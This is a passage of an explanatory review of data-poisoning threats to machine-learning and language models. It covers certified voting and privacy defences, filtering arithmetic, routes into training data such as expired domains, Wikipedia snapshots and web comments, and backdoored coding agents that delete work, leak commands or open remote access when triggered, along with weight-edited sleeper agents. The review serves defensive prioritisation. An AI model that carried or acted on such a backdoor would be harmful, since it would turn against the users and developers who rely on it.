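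A certificate for one prompt doesn't cover the same prompt with a trigger added, but the developer can also count the votes on the triggered prompt when it arrives. If 900 of 1,000 models agree and the attacker controlled at most 250 examples, models trained on the clean data would have produced the same winner. This holds even if some of the 1,000 models are poisoned, because the formula covers every dataset within 400 changes of the one the developer used, including the clean one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, add the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data.

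The certified counts depend heavily on how much data each model needs. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The last column shows how many training images an attacker could add or delete with the defence still certifying correct answers for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Certified count |
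|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

The certified count can never exceed half the number of parts, so a developer who wants a higher count needs more models, each trained on less data. A digit classifier can learn from 20 images, but on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, each model trained on about 50 photographs and was right only 23% of the time. Even the vote was right on fewer than half of the test images.

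Later methods use the votes more efficiently. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each example contribute to several models in a controlled way. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading answers, so votes for other answers aren't wasted. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts and 32 models per part, it certified 51.8% of test images against 18 poisoned images and 47.6% against 20. That is about twice as many poisoned images as in Levine and Feizi's result, but it took 1,600 models.

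Certificates are much larger if the attacker can only change labels, because every model can then learn from all the images without their labels. Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels this way, with 89% accuracy. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many changed labels it takes to flip a model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. With one type of model, they certified a median of 219 changed labels when they split CIFAR-10 into 10 parts, but only 173 when they split it into 1,000. Splitting the data so finely may therefore be unnecessary when each model is robust by itself. However, the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and a certificate against changed labels doesn't cover an attacker who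 publishes new web pages.

### Why the vote is too costly for pretraining

Wang and Feizi tested the vote on a larger dataset, 1.28 million ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network was 52.5% accurate. Accuracy fell to 35.9% when the data was split into three parts, and to 18.3% with 16 parts, which can certify a prediction against at most eight poisoned images. Training got faster because they used narrower networks for the smaller parts, but classifying the test images took six to eight times as long with 16 parts.

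As a rule of thumb, they suggest that the number of parts a developer can use without losing much accuracy is the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples the task requires. Other defences may face a similar limit. If the lethal dose conjecture of Wang and colleagues is right, no defence can tolerate more than a constant factor times as many poisoned examples as a vote among models that learn as efficiently as possible.

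To certify a language model's answer against 250 poisoned documents, the developer needs to split the training data into at least 500 parts and train a model on each, even if all the models agree. If Souly and colleagues had split the 260 billion tokens of their largest pretraining run this way, each part would have held 520 million tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters. Even a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would be enough for only 500 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, and all 500 would have to run for every answer.

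The vote often helps in practice even when the certificate is useless. Wang and Feizi used 32 poisoned images to plant a backdoor with a large, visible patch, which worked 70% of the time on a single network and 23% on the vote of 16 networks. The poisoned fraction was about the same in each part as in the whole dataset, but each network saw only about two poisoned images, so the lower success rate is further evidence that the number of poisoned images matters. With 384 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on 97% of images despite the vote. With 1,281 poisoned images and a one-pixel patch, which is harder to learn, the vote reduced the success rate from 67% to 0.35%.

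### Certificates for generated text

Language models are harder to certify because changing one token changes the context for all the later ones. Certifying each token separately, as if the earlier ones were fixed, therefore doesn't protect the whole answer. A harmless change of wording also counts as a successful attack under the ordinary certificate, so *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* introduces a separate certificate that a chosen harmful word or phrase can't win the vote.

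The number of votes an attacker must change can depend heavily on which word the attacker wants to win. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of an answer, with eight votes for "You", six for "I" and six for "To". An attacker can replace "You" with "I" by changing two votes. To make a harmful word win that nobody voted for, the attacker has to take votes from all three words. Changing five votes can at best produce a four-way tie at five votes each, so the attacker needs to change six to win outright.

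The largest test used 50,000 examples of an assistant calling software tools. The researchers split them into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. The models' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. One answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3, though a developer with enough processors could run the models in parallel. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answering about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median number of changes needed to 163.

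Each part had only 100 examples, so most of the models' ability must have come from the pretrained model they shared. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. If the shared model already had a backdoor from pretraining, all 500 copies would start with it and could all vote for the attacker's answer.

The same paper tested preference training with the data split into 20 parts. If an attacker changed nine examples, a plain vote guaranteed that the first word would stay the same on only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. A run-off raised this to 42% to 62%. Real attacks were much less successful than the guarantees allow. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen company or topic, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model but never more than 6% against the vote.

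### Differential privacy

Differential privacy also limits the effect of each example, but with random noise instead of separate models. Developers usually cap the size of each example's gradient and add noise to every training step. If training has privacy parameter $\gamma$, adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\gamma}$.

To find the effect of $k$ poisoned examples, add them one at a time. Each step multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\gamma}$, so together

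$$\Pr[\text{attacker succeeds with } k \text{ examples}] \;\le\; e^{k\gamma}\,\Pr[\text{same outcome on clean data}]$$

As with the vote, this bound applies to a single input or trigger and doesn't depend on the poisoned fraction. Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 0.1% chance of giving the attacker's answer to some prompt. If $\gamma$ is 1, one poisoned example can raise this chance to at most 0.27%, and four can raise it to at most 5.5%. With seven, the bound is above 100%, so it gives no protection. To guarantee that the chance stays below 10% with 250 poisoned examples, the developer would need $\gamma$ to be about 0.018, whereas private training of neural networks commonly uses values between 1 and 10.

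A smaller $\gamma$ requires more noise, which lowers accuracy, although the noise averages out more easily over a larger dataset. Most practical methods also use a weaker definition that adds a small failure probability, which also grows with the number of poisoned examples. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes the resulting guarantees as statistical and limited to certain settings. A real attack may still need many more poisoned examples than the bound implies, because the bound has to cover the worst possible attack.

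### The arithmetic of filtering

Developers could try to find and delete the poisoned documents. Suppose a filter catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, which would be very good for a test that doesn't know the trigger. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, the filter catches about 248 of them and flags a million clean ones, so about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. Reviewing the flagged documents at one a minute would take a person more than eight years of full-time work.

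The developer could skip the review and delete everything the filter flags. This would remove only 0.1% of the data overall, but a filter that looks for unusual documents would delete a much larger share of the rare material, such as text in small languages.

The attacker can also compensate for the filter. To get $k$ documents past a filter that catches a share $c$, the attacker has to plant

$$\frac{k}{1-c}$$

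If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker would need to plant 25,000 for 250 to get through. Those 25,000 would still make up only 0.0025% of the dataset. An attacker who can test documents against a copy of the filter could plant fewer by using only those that pass.

But a filter can stop an attack without catching every poisoned document. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, 100 poisoned documents were too few, so if an attacker plants 250 and doesn't expect a filter, catching 60% of them would be enough to stop that particular backdoor. Planting 25,000 documents unnoticed is also much harder than planting 250, especially if they all contain the same odd phrase.

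Defenders can look for that repetition. Deduplication removes copies, so an attacker can't just publish one page 250 times. But deduplication wouldn't have removed Souly and colleagues' poison, because each document had different text around the same trigger. A developer could instead search for phrases that are rare overall but recur in otherwise unrelated documents, though many innocent phrases, such as copyright notices, would also match.

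Records of where each document came from also let the developer limit how many documents it takes from any one source. If the limit is ten for each little-known website, an attacker using such sites needs at least 25 of them to place 250 poisoned documents. If a source later turns out to be malicious, the developer can use the records to remove everything from it and retrain if necessary. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poison first, while the defender can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards.

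A developer who can guess the planted behaviour can also use counterexamples to weaken a backdoor without finding the poison, as in Souly and colleagues' simulated alignment.

### Can a defender learn the trigger?

A developer who suspects a backdoor can also study the model to try to work out what triggers it. If the backdoor responds to a general condition, such as a writing style, the developer needs to identify that condition, because an attacker can get around a block on one trigger by producing new inputs that meet the same condition. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* examines whether an attacker could plant a backdoor whose condition only the attacker can recognise, much as only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid digital signature.

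An attacker who works only through labelled training examples can't plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn. A successful backdoor performs the planted behaviour only on new inputs that meet the rule, so anyone who watches the model's output can use it to sort inputs into triggered and untriggered. This means that the training procedure has learned the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to learn it too.

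The experiments used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, a list of 16 numbers counted as a trigger if the number at one secret position was large enough. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggered lists from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In another test, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sides' models then did no better than chance on new lists, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

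The paper also tested triggers that require up to ten separate strings to appear in the same input. Both the attacker and the defender needed more examples as the number of strings rose. The researchers tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each roughly three times the one before, and the two sides' median requirements were never more than one step apart. The defender also matched the attacker closely on three published backdoors that respond to sentence structure, writing style or a statistical pattern of words.

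These results depend on strong assumptions. The defender must have full access to the model and all its inputs. The rule must influence training only through the labels, which excludes attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness of training or tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret. The attack must also work on the same kinds of input that the poison contained. Above all, the defender needs representative inputs correctly labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor.

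A developer might get such examples from testers or from an investigation after an attack. The paper also reports getting them from the model itself with an existing method that searches for likely trigger strings. For triggers with one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about one step more, and with ten strings most of the defender's runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search started from the exact sentence that the backdoor made the model produce, which a real defender would have to discover or guess.

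## Which poisoning threats are realistic enough to prioritise?

Backdoors in models that can run commands deserve the most attention, especially when a developer builds on models or fine-tuning data from strangers. Attempts to lower a large language model's overall accuracy deserve the least, because they need the most poisoned data and gain the attacker little. The threats in between are harder to rank. There is little public evidence of successful attacks on real training data, and criminals have easier ways to hijack an AI agent.

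### What it costs to reach the training data

The attacker has to get the poison into somebody's training set, which can cost more than writing it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) prices two ways of getting it in.

The first relies on expired domain names. Publishers of large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses and captions, and anyone training on the dataset has to download the images, sometimes years later. If a website's owner has let its domain name lapse by then, someone else can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor needed only 300 images, though in a smaller dataset.

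The buyer can't change the captions, however, because they are in the published list. To test how much this matters, Carlini and colleagues picked suitable captions, replaced the matching images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. With 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model gave a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. This figure is rough because they tried only ten labels in one model. A second attack, which made a safety filter flag a chosen image as obscene, worked more than 90% of the time. The domains for each attack would have cost up to $1,000.

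People were also still downloading these datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The other route is Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. An edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live site an hour later. Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits to estimate that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot. At that rate, getting 250 edits into a snapshot would take about 3,800 attempts, and Wikipedia would probably block the attacker first. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

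Both routes have partial fixes that take little effort. A dataset's publisher can list a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) for each image, so that downloaders can reject any image that has changed. Six of the ten datasets now include these hashes. But the check also rejects images that their owners have merely resized. In one older dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched the originals. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that arrive in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute hold.

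#### Comments on other people's pages

Most pretraining text comes from general web crawls, where an attacker can't know which pages a developer will keep. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a comment left on someone else's page would end up in a training set. The researchers examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing online. Instead they put their own text in place of comments on saved copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the public tools that developers use to extract and filter text. Extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

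$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

To get 250 comments into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,500 would have a comment section. Automated spam can easily reach that scale. Advertisements don't work because the text that the crawl saves doesn't include their content.

The evidence doesn't show that 6,500 comments can backdoor a language model. The comments averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged about 1,700 tokens. Two hundred and fifty comments therefore contain roughly 3% as much text as 250 of those documents, and nobody has shown that so little text is enough.

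The researchers also pretrained models on text that promoted one company over a rival, and the effect mostly disappeared after clean instruction tuning. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poison equal to 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the promoted company by 19 percentage points, which fell to 2.6 points after instruction tuning. No effect remained after tuning when the poisoned text read like ordinary prose, without question-and-answer markers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had found that planted product preferences survived clean post-training at the same poisoned fraction, so whether a preference survives probably depends on the model and the post-training.

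### Giving away a poisoned model

An attacker can avoid all these obstacles by training a model and giving it away. Many developers download models that strangers have fine-tuned, and they have no established way to certify that a model is free of backdoors. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can both make coding agents run an attacker's code.

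*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the post, is an experiment of this kind. It fine-tuned two open Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 solved coding tasks plus poisoned examples equal to 25% or 50% of that number. When the agent came across the trigger in a file or a tool's output, it was supposed to delete the user's work, leak the commands the user typed or open the computer to remote control.

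On tasks like those in training, the backdoor worked at least 86% of the time with either amount of poison. In unfamiliar code repositories, it worked 33% to 63% of the time with the smaller amount and 84% to 95% with the larger one. An attacker therefore needs more poison if the backdoor has to work in places the training data didn't cover.

The poisoned fine-tuning also made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have put users off. A short round of reinforcement learning fixed this in the smaller model. Its score on a set of terminal tasks had fallen from 31.0% to 24.1%, and the reinforcement learning raised it to 35.6%. The backdoor's success rate also rose, to 96.2%. The larger model stayed about seven points below its original score on a longer set of software tasks.

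An outsider could hardly slip this much poison into another company's dataset. The experiment is strong evidence about the danger of downloaded models, but it provides little evidence about attacks that use small amounts of poison. The poisoned examples taught the models to mention the trigger in their written reasoning before acting on it, and without this step the attack's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning would therefore have a good chance of noticing the attack.

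Someone who controls a model's weights may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how researchers backdoored a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. They also found that leading AI agents can spot such edits. Fine-tuning changes far more of the weights, so the same kind of inspection may not find a backdoor created by poisoned data.

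### Known incidents

Everything described so far is a demonstration or an estimate. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) insists on separating such results from confirmed attacks, and warns against combining several laboratory results and treating the combination as something that has happened. He studied a scenario in which a dormant instruction, hidden in a model or its surrounding software, makes many agents destructive at once. Experiments have shown the separate steps, but he found no public record of the whole sequence up to 5 August 2026.

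Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains to poison a dataset. They found one suspicious domain in a dataset of three million images, and its new owner was only serving advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. Song Tae-seop (2026), of the Korean news site Wikitree, likewise reports that researchers have seen no real misuse of the neuron-editing method.

Attacks on systems that keep learning from their users are better documented. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who worked on abuse prevention at Google, described at least four large campaigns in which spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. In 2016 Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post offensive messages within a day of its launch. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, describes poisoning as particularly relevant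 where developers continuously update a model with new data. Someone attacking such a model can see fairly soon whether the poison worked and try again, which is impossible with a pretraining run that takes months.

The clearest known attempts to poison language models are the anti-AI campaigns that have put a few thousand junk documents into Common Crawl. There is no evidence so far that these documents have affected any model.

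Criminals have meanwhile been attacking AI developers in ways that don't involve training data, though news reports often call these attacks "poisoning" too. Kovacs's *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (November 2026) reported that two releases of Microsoft's software for building agents contained code that stole login credentials. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a fake coding tool that gave attackers lasting remote access. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* covers the Miasma worm of June 2026, which infected 32 software packages in its first wave and later used developers' AI coding tools to run its code.

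Attacks may be more common than the few known incidents suggest. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems, points to survivorship bias: victims don't want to admit that someone compromised their systems, and successful attackers have no reason to advertise. Victims of malicious software also prefer to stay quiet, yet those cases regularly become public, probably in part because anyone can inspect a software package, while a model's backdoor becomes apparent only when someone triggers it. The lack of confirmed backdoors is therefore some evidence that such attacks are rare, but weaker evidence than a similar lack of malicious packages would be.

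### What practitioners and public bodies say

Companies worried about poisoning before language models became common. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), and ten named poisoning as the attack that would affect them most. Two named adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a finished model. But only six organisations, all large companies or governments, were ready to assign staff to the security of machine learning. Kumar and colleagues suspect that Tay's notoriety explains some of the concern about poisoning, so the answers may reflect publicity about the attack more than the risk it poses.

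In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about actual attacks and found some cases of both poisoning and evasion (fooling a finished model). Respondents who dismissed an attack as irrelevant often did so because the way they used the model made the attack infeasible. For example, a company that trains once on its own sensor readings is at little risk from people who publish web pages. The survey is evidence that poisoning happens, but it predates the widespread use of language models that can take actions.

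Public bodies don't offer a ranking that settles which poisoning threats to prioritise. NIST's 2025 catalogue sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, not by how likely they are. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the International AI Safety Reports, which experts write for governments, as authoritative on risk but lacking a sustained treatment of technical countermeasures. The closest thing to a ranking is the 2025 list of risks to language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. It places prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a finished model reads) first and data and model poisoning fourth. The list treats all poisoning as one risk, so it can't help a developer choose between defences against different attacker goals.

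### The dispute over realism

People who take poisoning seriously point to three developments that reinforce each other. Some attacks need only a few hundred examples, developers train on more and more text that outsiders can influence, and models increasingly act on users' computers instead of just answering questions. Sceptics accept most of the individual results but doubt that an attacker could combine them in practice.

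#### Small counts and useful behaviours

The attacks that need the fewest pretraining documents plant simple behaviours, such as gibberish, which few attackers would spend money on. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor that ran commands and worked on about 92% of prompts. If posting in comment sections succeeded on 0.13% of pages, the attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get that many documents into the training data.

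The reply to the sceptics is that the minimum amount of poisoned data could be far lower, and that attacks on fine-tuning need much less. About 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a customer-service agent leak data. The sceptics' argument is therefore strong for pretraining but weak for a company that buys fine-tuning data from contractors it hardly knows.

#### Whether real attackers use sophisticated methods

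Apruzzese and colleagues wrote a much-cited critique of this research field, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify a single real attacker who used gradients to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites them for the related view that the practical attacks on intrusion detectors are simple, blind changes that require no knowledge of the model.

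Both summaries are about fooling models that are already trained, but the argument also applies to some kinds of poisoning. Gradient matching, for example, relies on gradients from a model similar to the developer's. Backdooring a language model can be much simpler, and Souly and colleagues' pretraining poison required no gradients. The critique is therefore a good reason to give clean-label attacks on images a lower priority, but not to dismiss backdoors in language models.

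*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) makes a similar criticism of research on federated learning, in which many users' devices each train on their own data and send only the resulting model updates to a central server. It argues that earlier studies gave attackers an unrealistic amount of control. Under more realistic assumptions, simple defences with little overhead were enough to make systems highly robust to indiscriminate attacks. This fits the evidence on indiscriminate attacks elsewhere, but it doesn't cover backdoors.

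#### Unknown filters

Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows how well their filters work. The estimate for comments used one public set of filters, but a company that strips comments from web pages would block that route completely. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In tests by the comment study's researchers, such rewriting removed the poison meant to produce gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Rewriting could therefore stop the kind of backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining while letting most propaganda through.

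But secrecy also makes it hard to show that the filters are good enough. The public filters assess whole documents, so a poisoned comment can pass as part of a good page. Fixes also seem to spread unevenly. Several datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues' warning, but three large ones released after their paper first appeared had none.

Developers who work in smaller languages have more reason to worry about poisoning, because an attacker needs less text to make up a noticeable share of what exists in those languages. Carlini and colleagues found 22 of 35 non-English editions of Wikipedia easier to poison than the English one.

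#### Cheaper routes

The sceptics' best argument is that attackers have better options, such as prompt injection, which works on models that already exist, takes effect at once and lets the attacker keep trying until it succeeds. An attacker who poisons pretraining data can't choose the victim and must wait months to find out whether a company collected the poison, whether it got through the filters and whether the backdoor survived later training.

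For many backdoors, the attacker also has to put the trigger somewhere the model will read it. An attacker who can do that can usually put an ordinary malicious instruction there instead, which requires no poisoned training data.

A backdoor still has advantages over prompt injection. A well-trained agent may refuse an instruction it finds on a web page but still act on a backdoor, and a harmless-looking trigger is harder to filter out than an explicit command. As developers make models more resistant to prompt injection, backdoors become relatively more attractive to attackers. Some triggers, such as a date in 2026 or a company's name in a file path, also occur without the attacker's help. A backdoor with such a trigger can affect everyone who uses the model when the trigger is present, and users can't remove it by deleting a suspicious file. These natural triggers deserve more attention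 than secret phrases because attackers can't get the same effect with prompt injection.

### The four goals compared

The table applies the same five criteria to each goal. The entries for harm and gain are judgements, since no study has measured either across all four goals.

| Goal | Examples needed | Access needed | Chance of detection | Harm if it works | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
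| Indiscriminate attack | Usually a few per cent of the data or more | A large share of the data source | High, because ordinary accuracy tests reveal it | Lost time and a new training run | Disruption or protest; for spammers, a useless filter |
| Subpopulation attack | In proportion to the clean data on the group or topic | Web pages, comments or user feedback about it | Low, unless someone tests that group or topic | Repeated errors for everyone it concerns | Propaganda, sales or discrimination |
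| Targeted attack | Three images with unchecked labels, hundreds with checked ones | The target in advance, and often knowledge of the developer's model | Very low | One error, which can be serious in a security scanner | High for a few attackers, little for most |
| Backdoor | About 100 in fine-tuning; from 250 to perhaps many thousands in pretraining | Web pages, a data supplier or a published model | Low, unless a tester knows the trigger or the behaviour | Anything from gibberish to control of the user's computer | High if the model can act |

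The backdoor comes first mainly because it is hard to detect and can give the attacker control of a computer. Subpopulation and targeted attacks are also hard to detect, but neither gives the attacker that control.

Subpopulation attacks on language models come second. Companies and governments already spend money to shape what people read, so they have an obvious motive to shape what models answer. These attacks don't need a trigger, but the evidence that planted preferences survive post-training is mixed. A little-known product or a small country's politics is a more realistic target than vaccines, because the attacker has less text to outweigh.

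Targeted attacks matter in a few settings, such as smuggling and malware, where an attacker may care a great deal about one particular input. Most other attackers have no use for a single error they must prepare months ahead.

Which threats to prioritise depends on the system. A mail provider that retrains its filter on users' reports has good reason to put indiscriminate and subpopulation attacks first, since spammers have a financial motive to mislead such filters and have already tried. A company that runs a downloaded coding model should worry about backdoors in the model itself, while a laboratory that pretrains its own model has to watch its web data and its suppliers.

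Even people who agree on all this may disagree about how much to spend. Suppose a backdoored coding agent would cost a company $100 million. If the chance of that is one in 1,000 per year, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, which would justify a serious effort. If it is one in 100,000, the expected loss is only $1,000 a year, and the company should spend its money on defending against prompt injection instead. No available evidence shows which probability is closer to the truth. People will lean towards the higher one if they worry about patient, well-funded attackers such as intelligence agencies, and towards the lower one if they think mainly of criminals looking for quick money.

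Some precautions are worth taking at either probability because they also protect against more common attacks. Matsuoka recommends that software outside the model decide which actions an agent may take, and that the agent have no control over backups. An agent that can't reach the internet can't send stolen credentials to anyone, whether the instruction to do so came from poisoned training data, a malicious web page or an infected software package.
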